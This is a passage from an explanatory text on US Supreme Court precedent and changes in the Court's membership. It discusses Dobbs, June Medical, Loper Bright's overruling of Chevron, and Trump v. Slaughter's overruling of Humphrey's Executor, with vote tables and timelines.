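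A change of membership had less effect in *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020). Four years earlier, in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt*, the Court had voted 5–3 to strike down a Texas law that required doctors who performed abortions to have the right to admit patients to a nearby hospital. By the time the Court considered a nearly identical Louisiana law, Neil Gorsuch had filled Antonin Scalia's seat and Brett Kavanaugh had replaced Kennedy, who had voted against the Texas law. Both new justices voted to uphold the Louisiana law, and with the three dissenters from 2016 they would have had a majority.

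But Roberts, one of those three, voted to strike down the Louisiana law. He still believed the Texas case was wrongly decided, but thought precedent required the same result for the same kind of law. This is unusually clear evidence that stare decisis can change a justice's vote, since Roberts had put his contrary view on record. He did, however, reject the 2016 majority's method of weighing a law's medical benefits against its burdens on women. The four dissenters also rejected it, so the 2016 result survived without majority support for its reasoning.

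### How Mississippi's request grew

Mississippi's Gestational Age Act of 2018 banned most abortions after 15 weeks, roughly two months before viability. The state conceded that every federal court of appeals that had considered such bans would find its law unconstitutional. The trial court and the court of appeals struck it down, as *Rodriguez de Quijas* required, and the state then asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

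| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 15, 2020 | Mississippi asks the Court to hear the case |
| June 29, 2020 | The Court decides *June Medical* |
| September 18, 2020 | Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dies |
| September 29, 2020 | The petition comes up for the justices' private conference |
| October 26, 2020 | The Senate confirms Amy Coney Barrett |
| May 17, 2021 | The Court agrees to hear the case |
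| July 2021 | Mississippi's main brief asks the Court to overrule *Roe* and *Casey* |
| December 1, 2021 | The justices hear argument |
| June 24, 2022 | The Court overrules both decisions |

In its petition, the state asked whether all bans on elective abortion before viability were unconstitutional. It told the justices that its questions did "not require the Court to overturn *Roe* or *Casey*". After the Court agreed to hear the case, the state argued that the Constitution did not protect abortion and that the Court should overrule both precedents.

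Litman (2022), a law professor and strong critic of *Dobbs*, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Leah M. Litman* that this sequence reflected a political campaign to change the law through appointments. The timing supports her argument, though the larger request was not entirely new. Mississippi had already said in a footnote to its petition that the Court should not keep an erroneous precedent if it could not reconcile *Roe* and *Casey* with current facts or other cases. Lawyers also tend to ask for what they think they can get, so the change is better evidence of what Mississippi expected from Barrett than of what any justice had decided. The Court has not explained why it took more than seven months to act on the petition.

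### Two different majorities

The Court upheld Mississippi's law 6–3, but only five justices voted to overrule *Roe* and *Casey*. Roberts, the sixth, would have upheld the 15-week limit without deciding whether the Constitution protects abortion earlier in pregnancy. The table shows which justices supported a constitutional right to abortion in the three main cases.

| Seat | *Roe* (1973) | *Casey* (1992) | *Dobbs* (2022) |
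|---|---|---|---|
| Burger, Rehnquist, Roberts (chief justices) | For | Against | Left open |
| Douglas, Stevens, Kagan | For | For | For |
| Brennan, Souter, Sotomayor | For | For | For |
| Blackmun, Blackmun, Breyer | For | For | For |
| Stewart, O'Connor, Alito | For | For | Against |
| Powell, Kennedy, Kavanaugh | For | For | Against |
| Marshall, Thomas, Thomas | For | Against | Against |
| White, White, Barrett | Against | Against | Against |
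| Rehnquist, Scalia, Gorsuch | Against | Against | Against |

Thomas was the only justice who took part in both *Casey* and *Dobbs*, and he voted to overrule *Roe* both times. *Dobbs* is therefore a case of replacement. Compared with 1992, the decisive newcomers were Alito and Kavanaugh. The majority needed both of their votes because Roberts did not vote to overrule *Roe*, whereas his predecessor, Rehnquist, had.

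Barrett's appointment provided the fifth vote to overrule *Roe*. Comparing the Court in 2022 with the Court in 1992 obscures this, because White, who held the same seat in 1992, also opposed *Roe*. Ginsburg, who held it from 1993 to 2020, supported abortion rights. If she had still been on the Court in 2022 and the other justices had voted as they did, the Court would have upheld Mississippi's 15-week limit 5–4, but only four justices would have voted to end the constitutional right to abortion.

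### The majority's five considerations

Alito wrote the majority opinion in *Dobbs*, and Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan wrote a joint dissent. Alito argued that *Roe* was wrong. The Constitution does not mention abortion, and he applied a test that protects an unmentioned right only if it is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". He found that three-quarters of the states treated abortion as a crime at every stage of pregnancy in 1868, the year the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment. The dissenters objected to tying liberty to the views of 1868, when women could not vote. They added that the same test would defeat the rights to contraception and interracial marriage. Alito answered that those rights do not involve destroying what *Roe* called potential life.

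An error alone does not justify overruling, so Alito then turned to five considerations, starting with the nature of the error. He compared *Roe* to *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation, and called both "egregiously wrong". He argued that *Roe* had taken a moral question away from the voters, so people who wanted to protect fetal life could no longer win by persuading their legislators. The dissenters replied that the purpose of a right is to put some choices beyond the reach of majorities. On its own, Alito's argument would also count against *Barnette*, which he praised, because that decision took a question away from elected officials too. His argument therefore depends on his earlier claim that the Constitution does not contain a right to abortion.

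The quality of *Roe*'s reasoning was a stronger ground for overruling it. Alito wrote that the rules for three stages of pregnancy read like a statute and that neither side in the case had proposed them. He also questioned why viability should matter so much. It had moved from about 28 weeks in 1973 to 23 or 24, and it depends partly on the quality of the nearest hospital. Even some scholars who favored legal abortion had found the explanation in *Roe* inadequate. The dissenters repeated *Casey*'s answer, that a viable fetus is capable of independent existence and that viability is easier to apply than other lines. Roberts agreed with the majority in rejecting the viability line.

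Alito argued that the test was unworkable because nobody could say when a burden became "undue". In *Casey* itself, Stevens had applied the test to the waiting period and reached the opposite result from the joint opinion. The justices had disagreed again in *June Medical*, and Alito listed conflicts among the courts of appeals over parental notice, travel times and other matters. The dissenters found only two real conflicts on his list. In the others, they wrote, the laws or the facts had differed, or a later Supreme Court decision had settled the point. They also noted that judges apply vague standards every day in other fields.

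The dissenters then made the same argument against *Dobbs* itself. Under *Dobbs*, a court upholds an abortion law if the legislature could rationally have thought that it served a legitimate interest. The dissenters asked how this test would apply to a pregnant patient whose lung disease gave her a 30 to 50 percent chance of dying. They also expected disputes about travel to other states and abortion pills sent by mail. Judges continued to hear abortion cases after *Dobbs*. Two reached the Supreme Court in 2024, one about emergency abortions in Idaho and the other about federal rules for the abortion pill mifepristone. The Court disposed of both without deciding the main question.

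Alito's fourth consideration was the effect on other areas of law. He wrote that the Court had bent its ordinary rules in abortion cases, including its rules on who may sue, when a party may bring the same claim again, and how much of a law to strike down when only part of it is invalid. The dissenters were more worried that overruling *Casey* would make other rights less secure, because later decisions on same-sex relationships and marriage had relied on it. Alito wrote that nothing in *Dobbs* cast doubt on precedents that do not concern abortion, but Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider several of them. In November 2025 the Court declined to hear a request to overrule its 2015 decision on same-sex marriage.

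The sharpest disagreement was over reliance. Alito counted only concrete plans, such as those people make about property and contracts. He pointed out that the Court had conceded in *Casey* that most abortions follow unplanned pregnancies and that people could quickly adjust their family planning to a new law. He thought courts were poorly placed to measure any wider effect on women's lives. Kavanaugh added that businesses had relied on *Adkins*, and a whole region on *Plessy*, before the Court overruled them. The dissenters answered that women had planned their relationships and their lives around the availability of abortion. The difficulty of measuring this kind of reliance is a poor reason to disregard it, and Kavanaugh's examples show only that reliance can be outweighed.

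### Whether only the membership had changed

The dissenters wrote that the Court was reversing course for a single reason, "because the composition of this Court has changed", an accusation Marshall had also made in *Payne*. They argued that the majority could point to no important change in law or fact since *Casey*, and that it had overruled *Roe* and *Casey* "because it has always despised them, and now it has the votes".

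Alito answered that a court need not wait for circumstances to change before correcting an egregious error. He asked whether the dissenters really thought it would have been wrong to overrule *Plessy* before the country had lived with segregation for half a century. He also cited *Barnette*, which overruled *Gobitis* after three years although, in his view, nothing had changed except the Court's recognition of its mistake. He rejected the concern in *Casey* about appearances, writing that the justices have no authority to let the expected public reaction influence a decision. If new developments were needed, he thought the most important was that *Casey* had failed to end the national division over abortion. Twenty-six states had asked the Court to overrule *Roe*.

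The dissenters replied that *Barnette* came about because individual justices changed their minds, before anyone had much reason to rely on *Gobitis*. This explanation is only partly right, since the *Barnette* majority also needed a vote from one of the two new justices. Alito's description also omits the new appointments.

The dissenters' claim that a change in membership explains the result is hard to dispute. Rehnquist and Scalia had already made most of the majority's main arguments in *Casey*, and Alito quoted both of them repeatedly. Four justices accepted those arguments in 1992 and five did in 2022, and no justice who heard both cases changed sides. But this does not settle whether the majority's reasons were sound. The result in *Casey* had also depended on who was on the Court, and the dissenters did not think that this made it wrong.

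### Roberts's narrower route

Roberts agreed that the viability line should go, but he considered it separate from the right itself. In his view, *Roe* had established both that a woman may choose to end a pregnancy and that the state may not override that choice before viability. He reasoned that a right to choose requires only a reasonable opportunity to do so. Most women learn that they are pregnant by about six weeks, and nearly all know by the end of the first three months. He therefore thought fifteen weeks was enough, except perhaps in rare circumstances.

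The Court could then have upheld Mississippi's law and left the larger question for another case. Roberts noted that the state had originally requested something close to this, and he accused the majority of rewarding the state's "gambit". His approach would also have disturbed fewer plans. Women may have relied on access to abortion, he wrote, but hardly on access after 15 weeks. He did not share the "relentless freedom from doubt on the legal issue" that he saw in both the majority opinion and the dissent.

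Neither side accepted Roberts's compromise. The clinic's lawyer had called a similar idea "completely unworkable" at argument because it would leave courts with no clear line. Alito objected that *Casey* had described viability as *Roe*'s "central holding", so Roberts could not discard it in the name of precedent. He also noted that some states had already passed limits as early as six weeks, so the Court would soon have had to decide how short a reasonable opportunity could be. Roberts replied that a total ban would still have violated binding precedent in the meantime. His position would have overruled part of *Roe* and *Casey*, so it was moderate only compared with the majority's decision to overrule both cases entirely.

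### What became illegal, and where

*Dobbs* removed a constitutional limit on the states' power to ban abortion, so whether abortion was legal now depended on each state's own law. Kavanaugh emphasized that states such as New York, California and Illinois could continue to allow it. Other states had passed "trigger laws", written to take effect if *Roe* was overturned. Bernick counted 11 states where the decision triggered bans in 2022, and nine more with pre-*Roe* bans whose status was uncertain.

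Mississippi also had a trigger law, which took effect within two weeks and banned nearly all abortions, so the 15-week limit that had been before the justices hardly mattered. On June 23, 2022, a woman ten weeks pregnant had the same constitutional right to an abortion in Mississippi and Illinois. A month later she could still have one in Illinois, but in Mississippi a doctor who performed it would usually be committing a crime.

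After *Dobbs*, voters added abortion rights to the constitutions of Michigan in 2022 and Ohio in 2023. In other states the question moved to the state courts, where changes in membership could again decide the outcome. In January 2023 South Carolina's highest court struck down a ban at about six weeks 3–2, relying on the state constitution. The justice who wrote the lead opinion then retired, and the legislature, which elects the state's judges, chose a successor. That August the court upheld a revised six-week ban 4–1. One justice from the January majority voted to uphold the new version, but with the successor's vote the ban would have survived 3–2 even if he had opposed it.

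*Dobbs* remained the controlling federal precedent in December 2026. Congress could still ban abortion nationwide or establish a national right to it, as the dissenters and Kavanaugh recognized, but it had done neither. All five justices who voted to overrule *Roe* were still on the Court. Of the nine who decided the case, only Breyer had left. He retired six days after the decision, and Ketanji Brown Jackson took his seat.

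## Administrative law: Chevron and Humphrey's Executor overruled, 2024 to 2026

The six justices who upheld Mississippi's abortion law in *Dobbs* later overruled two precedents about federal agencies. In June 2024 they overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In June 2026 they overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which allowed Congress to protect members of independent commissions from dismissal at will. New appointments explain much of both reversals. But Clarence Thomas, who voted to overrule *Chevron*, had once extended it, and the Court had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* since 2010.

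### What *Chevron* required

Congress often writes statutes in general terms and leaves an agency to carry them out. The Clean Air Act required a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of air pollution, but it was unclear whether a source was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency chose the whole plant, so a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the agency 6–0, with three justices not taking part.

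Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion in *Chevron* gave judges two steps. They first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had settled the exact question. If it had, its answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even one they would not have chosen themselves. Stevens reasoned that filling gaps in a statute involves policy, and that agencies know their subject and answer to an elected president.

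The doctrine favored whichever party controlled the agencies. In 1984 it protected a Republican administration's deregulation, and many conservatives welcomed it. By 2024 federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization.

Thomas extended the doctrine in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). The Federal Communications Commission had classified cable internet as an "information service", which spared cable companies from having to open their lines to rival providers. A federal court of appeals had read the statute differently in an earlier case, and it followed that precedent when it reviewed the classification. Thomas, writing for a 6–3 majority, held that the agency's reasonable reading displaced the earlier judicial one unless the court had found the statute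 unambiguous. Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that this allowed officials to reverse judicial decisions.

### *Loper Bright*

Herring fishermen brought the challenge that ended *Chevron*. A federal rule could require them to pay up to $710 a day for observers who collected data on their boats. The statute let the government place observers on fishing boats but did not clearly specify who would pay for them in the herring fishery. Two courts of appeals upheld the rule under *Chevron*.

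In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (Supreme Court, 2024), the justices overruled *Chevron* 6–3 and sent both cases back. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires a court reviewing an agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". He concluded that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view if its reasoning or experience is persuasive. Congress may also still give an agency discretion, within limits that the courts enforce. But Roberts would not treat every ambiguity as a grant of discretion, since many are accidents of drafting.

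Roberts then explained why precedent did not require the Court to keep *Chevron*. Stevens had not mentioned the 1946 Act in *Chevron*, and no later decision had reconciled the two. Judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute had to be before they deferred, and the Court had added one exception after another. Roberts also thought nobody could reasonably rely on *Chevron*, because the justices had not deferred to an agency under it since 2016 and it let agencies change their readings of a statute. The point about 2016 resembles the argument in *Janus* that unions should have noticed the Court's doubts about *Abood*. Roberts's point is weaker than it looks, because lower courts still had to apply *Chevron* and most cases end there.

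Elena Kagan's dissent began with examples of questions that agencies answer. When does a chain of amino acids count as a "protein" that the Food and Drug Administration must regulate as a biological product? Are Washington State's western gray squirrels a "distinct" population if they live apart from other squirrels but have similar genes? How many flights over the Grand Canyon are compatible with restoring its "natural quiet"? She argued that Congress would want experts to answer the first two and accountable officials to answer the third. Roberts replied that courts had handled technical statutes before 1984 with help from the parties and the agency.

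Kagan's examples are most persuasive where legal reasoning cannot settle the question, as with the Grand Canyon flights. Roberts's opinion recognizes that Congress can delegate discretion to agencies, which may cover some of her examples. The practical effect of *Loper Bright* therefore depends partly on how often judges find that Congress has done so.

Kagan also thought that *Chevron* deserved unusually strong protection as precedent, because Congress could have changed the rule at any time in forty years and had not. She said the majority lacked the special justification needed to overrule such a precedent, and wrote that it "disdains restraint, and grasps for power".

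#### What happened to earlier decisions

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*'s method of deciding cases but left in place the decisions that had used it. Roberts wrote that holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the Clean Air Act holding in *Chevron* itself, remain in force. The fact that a holding relied on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overturn it. A company can therefore still treat a whole plant as one source under the rule that Stevens upheld.

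Kagan was not reassured. She wrote that judges who want to discard an old decision can always find something to call a special justification, and that agency readings no court had reviewed lacked the protection of precedent. Three days later, in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, the Court held that the six-year deadline for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first injures the challenger, so a new business can sue over a rule that is decades old.

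The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) quoted the environmental lawyer Andy Mergen's warning of instability for industries that need clear signals from regulators. Internet regulation soon offered an example. The Federal Communications Commission had reversed its classification of broadband in 2015, 2017 and 2024. A court of appeals had upheld the first two changes under *Chevron*. In January 2025 another court of appeals, interpreting the law without deferring to the agency, held that broadband is an information service and struck down the 2024 change. That court will no longer accept the other classification simply because a later commission chooses it. Agencies can still win without deference, as in March 2025, when the justices voted 7–2 to uphold a federal rule on gun-making kits without invoking *Chevron*.

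### Three appointments and a change of mind

None of the six justices who decided *Chevron* was still on the Court in 2024, so *Loper Bright* counts as replacement by default in the vote comparison. *Brand X* is a more useful starting point. In 2005 all nine justices accepted *Chevron*'s basic framework, although they disagreed about how to apply it. Of those nine, only Thomas also voted in *Loper Bright*.

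Thomas had changed his mind gradually. In 2015 he questioned whether the Constitution allows judges to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. In 2020, when the Court declined to hear a tax case called *Baldwin v. United States*, he wrote that *Brand X* appeared to conflict with both the Constitution and the 1946 Act. He acknowledged that he had written *Brand X* and added that it is "never too late" to adopt a better-considered view. This is the clearest form of conversion, since Thomas rejected his own opinion and explained why. But the Court would still have overruled *Chevron* 5–4 if he had voted to keep it.

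Donald Trump's three appointees, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett, supplied half of the majority. If their predecessors, Scalia, Kennedy and Ginsburg, had remained and voted to keep the doctrine, it would have survived 6–3. The appointments secured a majority against *Chevron*, but one might have formed without them, because Scalia and Kennedy had developed doubts. Scalia defended *Chevron* for most of his career, yet in 2015 he complained that the Court had built its law of deference "heedless of the original design" of the 1946 Act. Kennedy, who had joined *Brand X*, wrote in June 2018 that the Court should reconsider *Chevron*'s premises, and announced his retirement days later. If both had voted to overrule *Chevron*, they would have formed a majority with Roberts, Thomas and Samuel Alito.

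### Were the new justices chosen for their views on agencies?

The evidence that the White House cared about this subject is much more direct than the evidence about Grant and the greenbacks. In February 2018 Don McGahn, the White House counsel who managed Trump's judicial nominations, told a conservative conference that selecting judges and cutting regulation were parts of one coherent plan. In July of that year, Politico reported that the White House had promoted Kavanaugh to business groups by pointing out that he had ruled against federal regulators 75 times.

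Gorsuch and Kavanaugh had made their views public. In August 2016 Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote an opinion attacking *Chevron* and *Brand X*. Trump's campaign added him to its published list of possible nominees the following month. Kavanaugh had criticized *Humphrey's Executor* in a 2011 opinion and *Chevron* in a 2016 law review article, which Roberts cited in *Loper Bright*. Barrett had written much less about agencies.

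Earlier presidents also had reason to know their nominees' views on executive power. In a speech in 2000, five years before George W. Bush nominated him, Alito endorsed the theory that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. He said that he and his colleagues had promoted this theory as lawyers in Reagan's Justice Department.

The record shows that the White House knew how Gorsuch and Kavanaugh thought about agencies and treated those views as a reason to choose them. It does not prove that agency power was the main reason for any nomination. Conservative lawyers who doubted *Chevron* often held similar views on abortion, guns and religion, so a president who selected for one view tended to get the others. There is also no evidence that a nominee promised a vote.

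### *Myers* and *Humphrey's Executor*

Impeachment is the only way of removing officials that the Constitution mentions. The Court's first major decision on the subject was *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which a statute required. Myers sued for his lost pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote for a 6–3 majority that because the president must see that the laws are carried out, he must be able to remove the officials who carry them out.

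Nine years later the Court limited that principle. William Humphrey, a vocal opponent of regulation, was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 over policy disagreements. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon after his dismissal, and the executor of his estate sued for his pay.

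All nine justices ruled against Roosevelt. Justice George Sutherland reasoned that a postmaster's work is purely executive, whereas the FTC's was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", since the commission filled in the details of a general law, reported to Congress, and heard charges against companies. He concluded that Congress could protect such officials from removal by the president. Four members of the *Myers* majority, including Sutherland, were still on the Court. Together with the two remaining *Myers* dissenters, they made up a majority without the justices appointed since.

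Within weeks of the ruling, the House cited *Humphrey's Executor* when it added for-cause removal protection to its bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Later that year, Congress restored similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Dozens of commissions followed. Typically, their members serve fixed, overlapping terms and no party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats.

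### Sixteen years of narrowing

The Court still upheld removal protection in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), by a vote of 7–1 with Scalia dissenting. The case concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. Chief Justice William Rehnquist abandoned Sutherland's categories and asked whether the protection kept the president from doing his job. He also wrote that the FTC's powers in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree.

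In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court voted 5–4 to strike down a double layer of protection against removal. Members of a board that supervised auditors could be removed only for cause, as could the commissioners who could remove them. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court held 5–4 that Congress could not protect an agency's single director from removal without cause. Roberts wrote both opinions and left *Humphrey's Executor* standing. In a part of his *Seila Law* opinion joined by Alito and Kavanaugh, he suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a multimember agency. Thomas and Gorsuch wanted to repudiate what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

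The Court applied *Seila Law* to the director of a housing finance agency in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Kagan, who had written the dissent in *Seila Law*, voted with the majority on this point because she considered herself bound by the earlier decision.

The table gives the votes on whether each limit on removal was valid.

| Seat | *Morrison* (1988) | *Free Enterprise* (2010) | *Seila Law* (2020) | *Slaughter* (2026) |
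|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist, then Roberts (chief justice) | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Marshall, then Thomas | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| O'Connor, then Alito | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Scalia, then Gorsuch | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Kennedy, then Kavanaugh | – | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| White, Ginsburg, then Barrett | Valid | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
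| Brennan, Souter, then Sotomayor | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Blackmun, Breyer, then Jackson | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Stevens, then Kagan | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The largest change came between 1988 and 2010. Scalia and Stevens, the only justices who voted in both cases, did not change sides. Roberts, Thomas and Alito each voted against removal limits in 2010, whereas their predecessors had voted for one in 1988. Kennedy, who had not taken part in the 1988 case, joined them. Republican presidents had appointed two of those predecessors, Rehnquist and Sandra Day O'Connor, so party alone does not explain the change. The successors belonged to a later generation of conservative lawyers, many more of whom accepted the view in Scalia's lone dissent.

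Trump's appointments changed the vote in only one seat, Barrett's, and the 2026 majority did not need her vote. But these cases did not all raise the same question, and a justice willing to strike down an unusual arrangement might have hesitated to strike down the FTC's. Kennedy never voted on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

### A precedent under suspension

Within months of returning to office in January 2025, Trump began dismissing Democratic members of independent commissions without giving the reasons the statutes required. Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB and Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC were among those who sued. Trump had nominated Slaughter to one of the FTC's Democratic seats in 2018. Her dismissal letter said her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

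| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | Trump dismisses Wilcox |
| March 2025 | Trump dismisses Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's other Democrat |
| April 7, 2025 | The full D.C. Circuit leaves in place an order reinstating Wilcox |
| May 22, 2025 | The Supreme Court suspends that order |
| July 17, 2025 | A trial judge orders Slaughter's reinstatement |
| September 2, 2025 | A D.C. Circuit panel leaves that order in place |
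| September 22, 2025 | The Supreme Court suspends it and agrees to hear the case |
| December 8, 2025 | The justices hear argument |
| June 29, 2026 | The Court overrules *Humphrey's Executor* |

The government asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend the order reinstating Wilcox. The court refused because the Supreme Court had repeatedly left *Humphrey's Executor* in place. The justices then suspended the order themselves, explaining that the government would probably succeed in showing that the NLRB exercises considerable executive power. They did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, but most readers took the decision as a hint that they would.

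The D.C. Circuit panel in Slaughter's case still followed *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the panel saw no likelihood that the government would succeed, because the precedent was "controlling and directly on point". *Humphrey's Executor* had concerned the FTC itself, whatever the order in Wilcox's case implied about the NLRB. Judge Neomi Rao dissented. The panel was right under the rule in *Rodriguez de Quijas*, even if the justices were about to overrule the precedent.

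The ABA Journal reported that legal experts had long expected *Humphrey's Executor* to be overruled, and Roberts called it a "dried husk" at the argument in December 2025. Three days before that argument, a different D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the president in Wilcox's case without declaring the precedent dead, reasoning that it did not cover an agency with the NLRB's powers.

Although the D.C. Circuit had followed *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court suspended Slaughter's reinstatement on September 22 while it considered the case (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). In a dissent quoted by Good Morning America (2025), Kagan objected that the president could not dismiss an FTC commissioner "without any reason" unless the Court reversed the rule in *Humphrey's Executor*. That rule remained the law for lower courts for the next nine months, but Slaughter, the person it most plainly protected,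 could not do her job during that time.

### The decision in *Slaughter*

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (Supreme Court, 2026), the Court held 6–3 that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. Roberts argued that removal is part of the "executive Power" that the Constitution gives to the president, so Congress cannot reduce it. He relied heavily on the 1789 laws in which the First Congress created the first executive departments, because those laws assumed the president could dismiss the departments' heads.

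Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed that last step. In her view, Congress in 1789 debated whether the president could remove officials when Congress had set no limits on removal, and did not decide whether it could set such limits. She also quoted Alexander Hamilton, who told voters while campaigning for the Constitution's ratification that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts answered that Hamilton may have used "displace" to mean "replace" and had in any case taken the president's side by 1793.

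#### The last step in a line of cases?

Roberts presented the overruling as little more than a formality. Decisions after *Humphrey's Executor* had treated making rules, hearing charges and filing lawsuits as executive work, and the FTC does all three. Roberts wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* protected only agencies with no executive power, so by its own terms it no longer covered the FTC. He wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." Slaughter's lawyers did not argue that the modern FTC exercises no executive power.

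He then went through the usual considerations for overruling a precedent. He said that *Humphrey's Executor* was poorly reasoned and fitted badly with later decisions, and that lower courts disagreed about which agencies it covered. He did not consider Congress's reliance on it legitimate, because one branch of government cannot acquire another's power by holding it for a long time.

Sotomayor read the same cases differently. In her account, *Morrison* had extended removal protection to a new kind of official, while *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law* had distinguished *Humphrey's Executor* but left it in place. Roberts himself had suggested the multimember commission as a remedy in 2020. She attributed the recent confusion in the lower courts to the Supreme Court's own emergency orders. She called the reversal a "bait and switch" because Congress had spent ninety years building agencies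 with the Court's approval. She read a summary of her dissent from the bench, which FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* described as a rare sign of strong disagreement.

Each of them is right about part of the record. By 2026 no justice defended Sutherland's claim that the FTC had no executive power, so Roberts could fairly say that the original reasoning was gone. But while discarding that reasoning, the Court had repeatedly left the result in place, and Congress and the commissioners had relied on it. Roberts was also completing a line of cases that he and others in the majority had largely created. He, Thomas and Alito had voted for every step since 2010.

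The two overrulings also put the dissenters in a slightly awkward position. Kagan defended deference to agencies in *Loper Bright* partly because they answer to the president, but in *Slaughter* she joined an opinion that valued some agencies because they were partly independent of him. Roberts took advantage of this by quoting a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a law professor, observed that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. The positions are compatible if, as Sotomayor argued, Congress may decide how much independence each agency should have.

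Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies broad power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because the president did not control them, but now he does. Taking those powers back would require a new statute, which a president could veto, so Congress would in practice need two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wanted the Court to limit such grants of power itself.

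### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in *Trump v. Cook*. In August 2025 he had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations, which she denied, that she had made false statements in mortgage applications. Unlike in Slaughter's case, he claimed to have cause. Roberts wrote for a majority that Cook could keep her post while her lawsuit continued. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* described the decision as resting on the narrow ground that the administration had not given her a chance to answer the charges.

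The Court also upheld the governors' for-cause protection. HR Dive reported that the majority relied on a "long tradition" of keeping monetary policy, including interest rates, free from the president's influence. That tradition goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and neither of which the president fully controlled.

Four justices dissented. According to the ABA Journal, Alito and Gorsuch thought the Court had taken up the case too early, while Thomas and Barrett thought the majority was wrong on the law. Roberts and Kavanaugh therefore needed the votes of the three *Slaughter* dissenters to form a majority. Kavanaugh was the only one of Trump's three appointees to side with Cook, and the decision that most restricted the president depended on his vote.

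Sotomayor welcomed the protection for the Federal Reserve but doubted that it fit the theory in *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve also enforces laws against private parties and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. She asked how close another agency's history must be to qualify if history can justify an exception for one agency with executive powers, and Roberts did not answer. The exception has a practical benefit, since investors would worry about a central bank that a president could control, but that benefit is not a constitutional argument for treating the FTC differently.

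### Effects on the agencies

The dismissals had changed the commissions well before the final ruling. For most of 2025, the NLRB had too few members without Wilcox to decide cases. By that autumn, only one of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's five seats was filled. When the Court decided *Slaughter*, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. The statute still allowed no more than three of the FTC's five members to belong to one party, but a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty without violating that limit.

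The ruling directly covered only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, including those that regulate energy markets and nuclear power. Trump had already removed Democrats from the agencies that oversee workplace discrimination law and product safety (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

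Roberts left open whether Congress may still protect judges of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court from removal. He also did not address officials who work under an agency's head, or ordinary civil servants. Supreme Court decisions since 1886 allow Congress to protect some lower-ranking officials. But if the president must be able to remove everyone who exercises executive power, it is hard to see why rank should matter. The government's lawyer accepted at argument that his reasoning also applied to lower-ranking officials.

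Congress can respond in ways that do not depend on for-cause protection. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could take powers away from the commissions, or forbid them to act without a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would give the minority a veto. It would also slow the agency, and would work only if the president filled the minority's seats.

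## How often new appointments are followed by overruling

Several of the overrulings described above are famous because a change of justices changed the result. They cannot show how often appointments lead to overruling, since few people write about the precedents that new justices left alone. Researchers have tried to find out by counting overrulings over long periods and comparing overruled precedents with those that survived.

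### The official count

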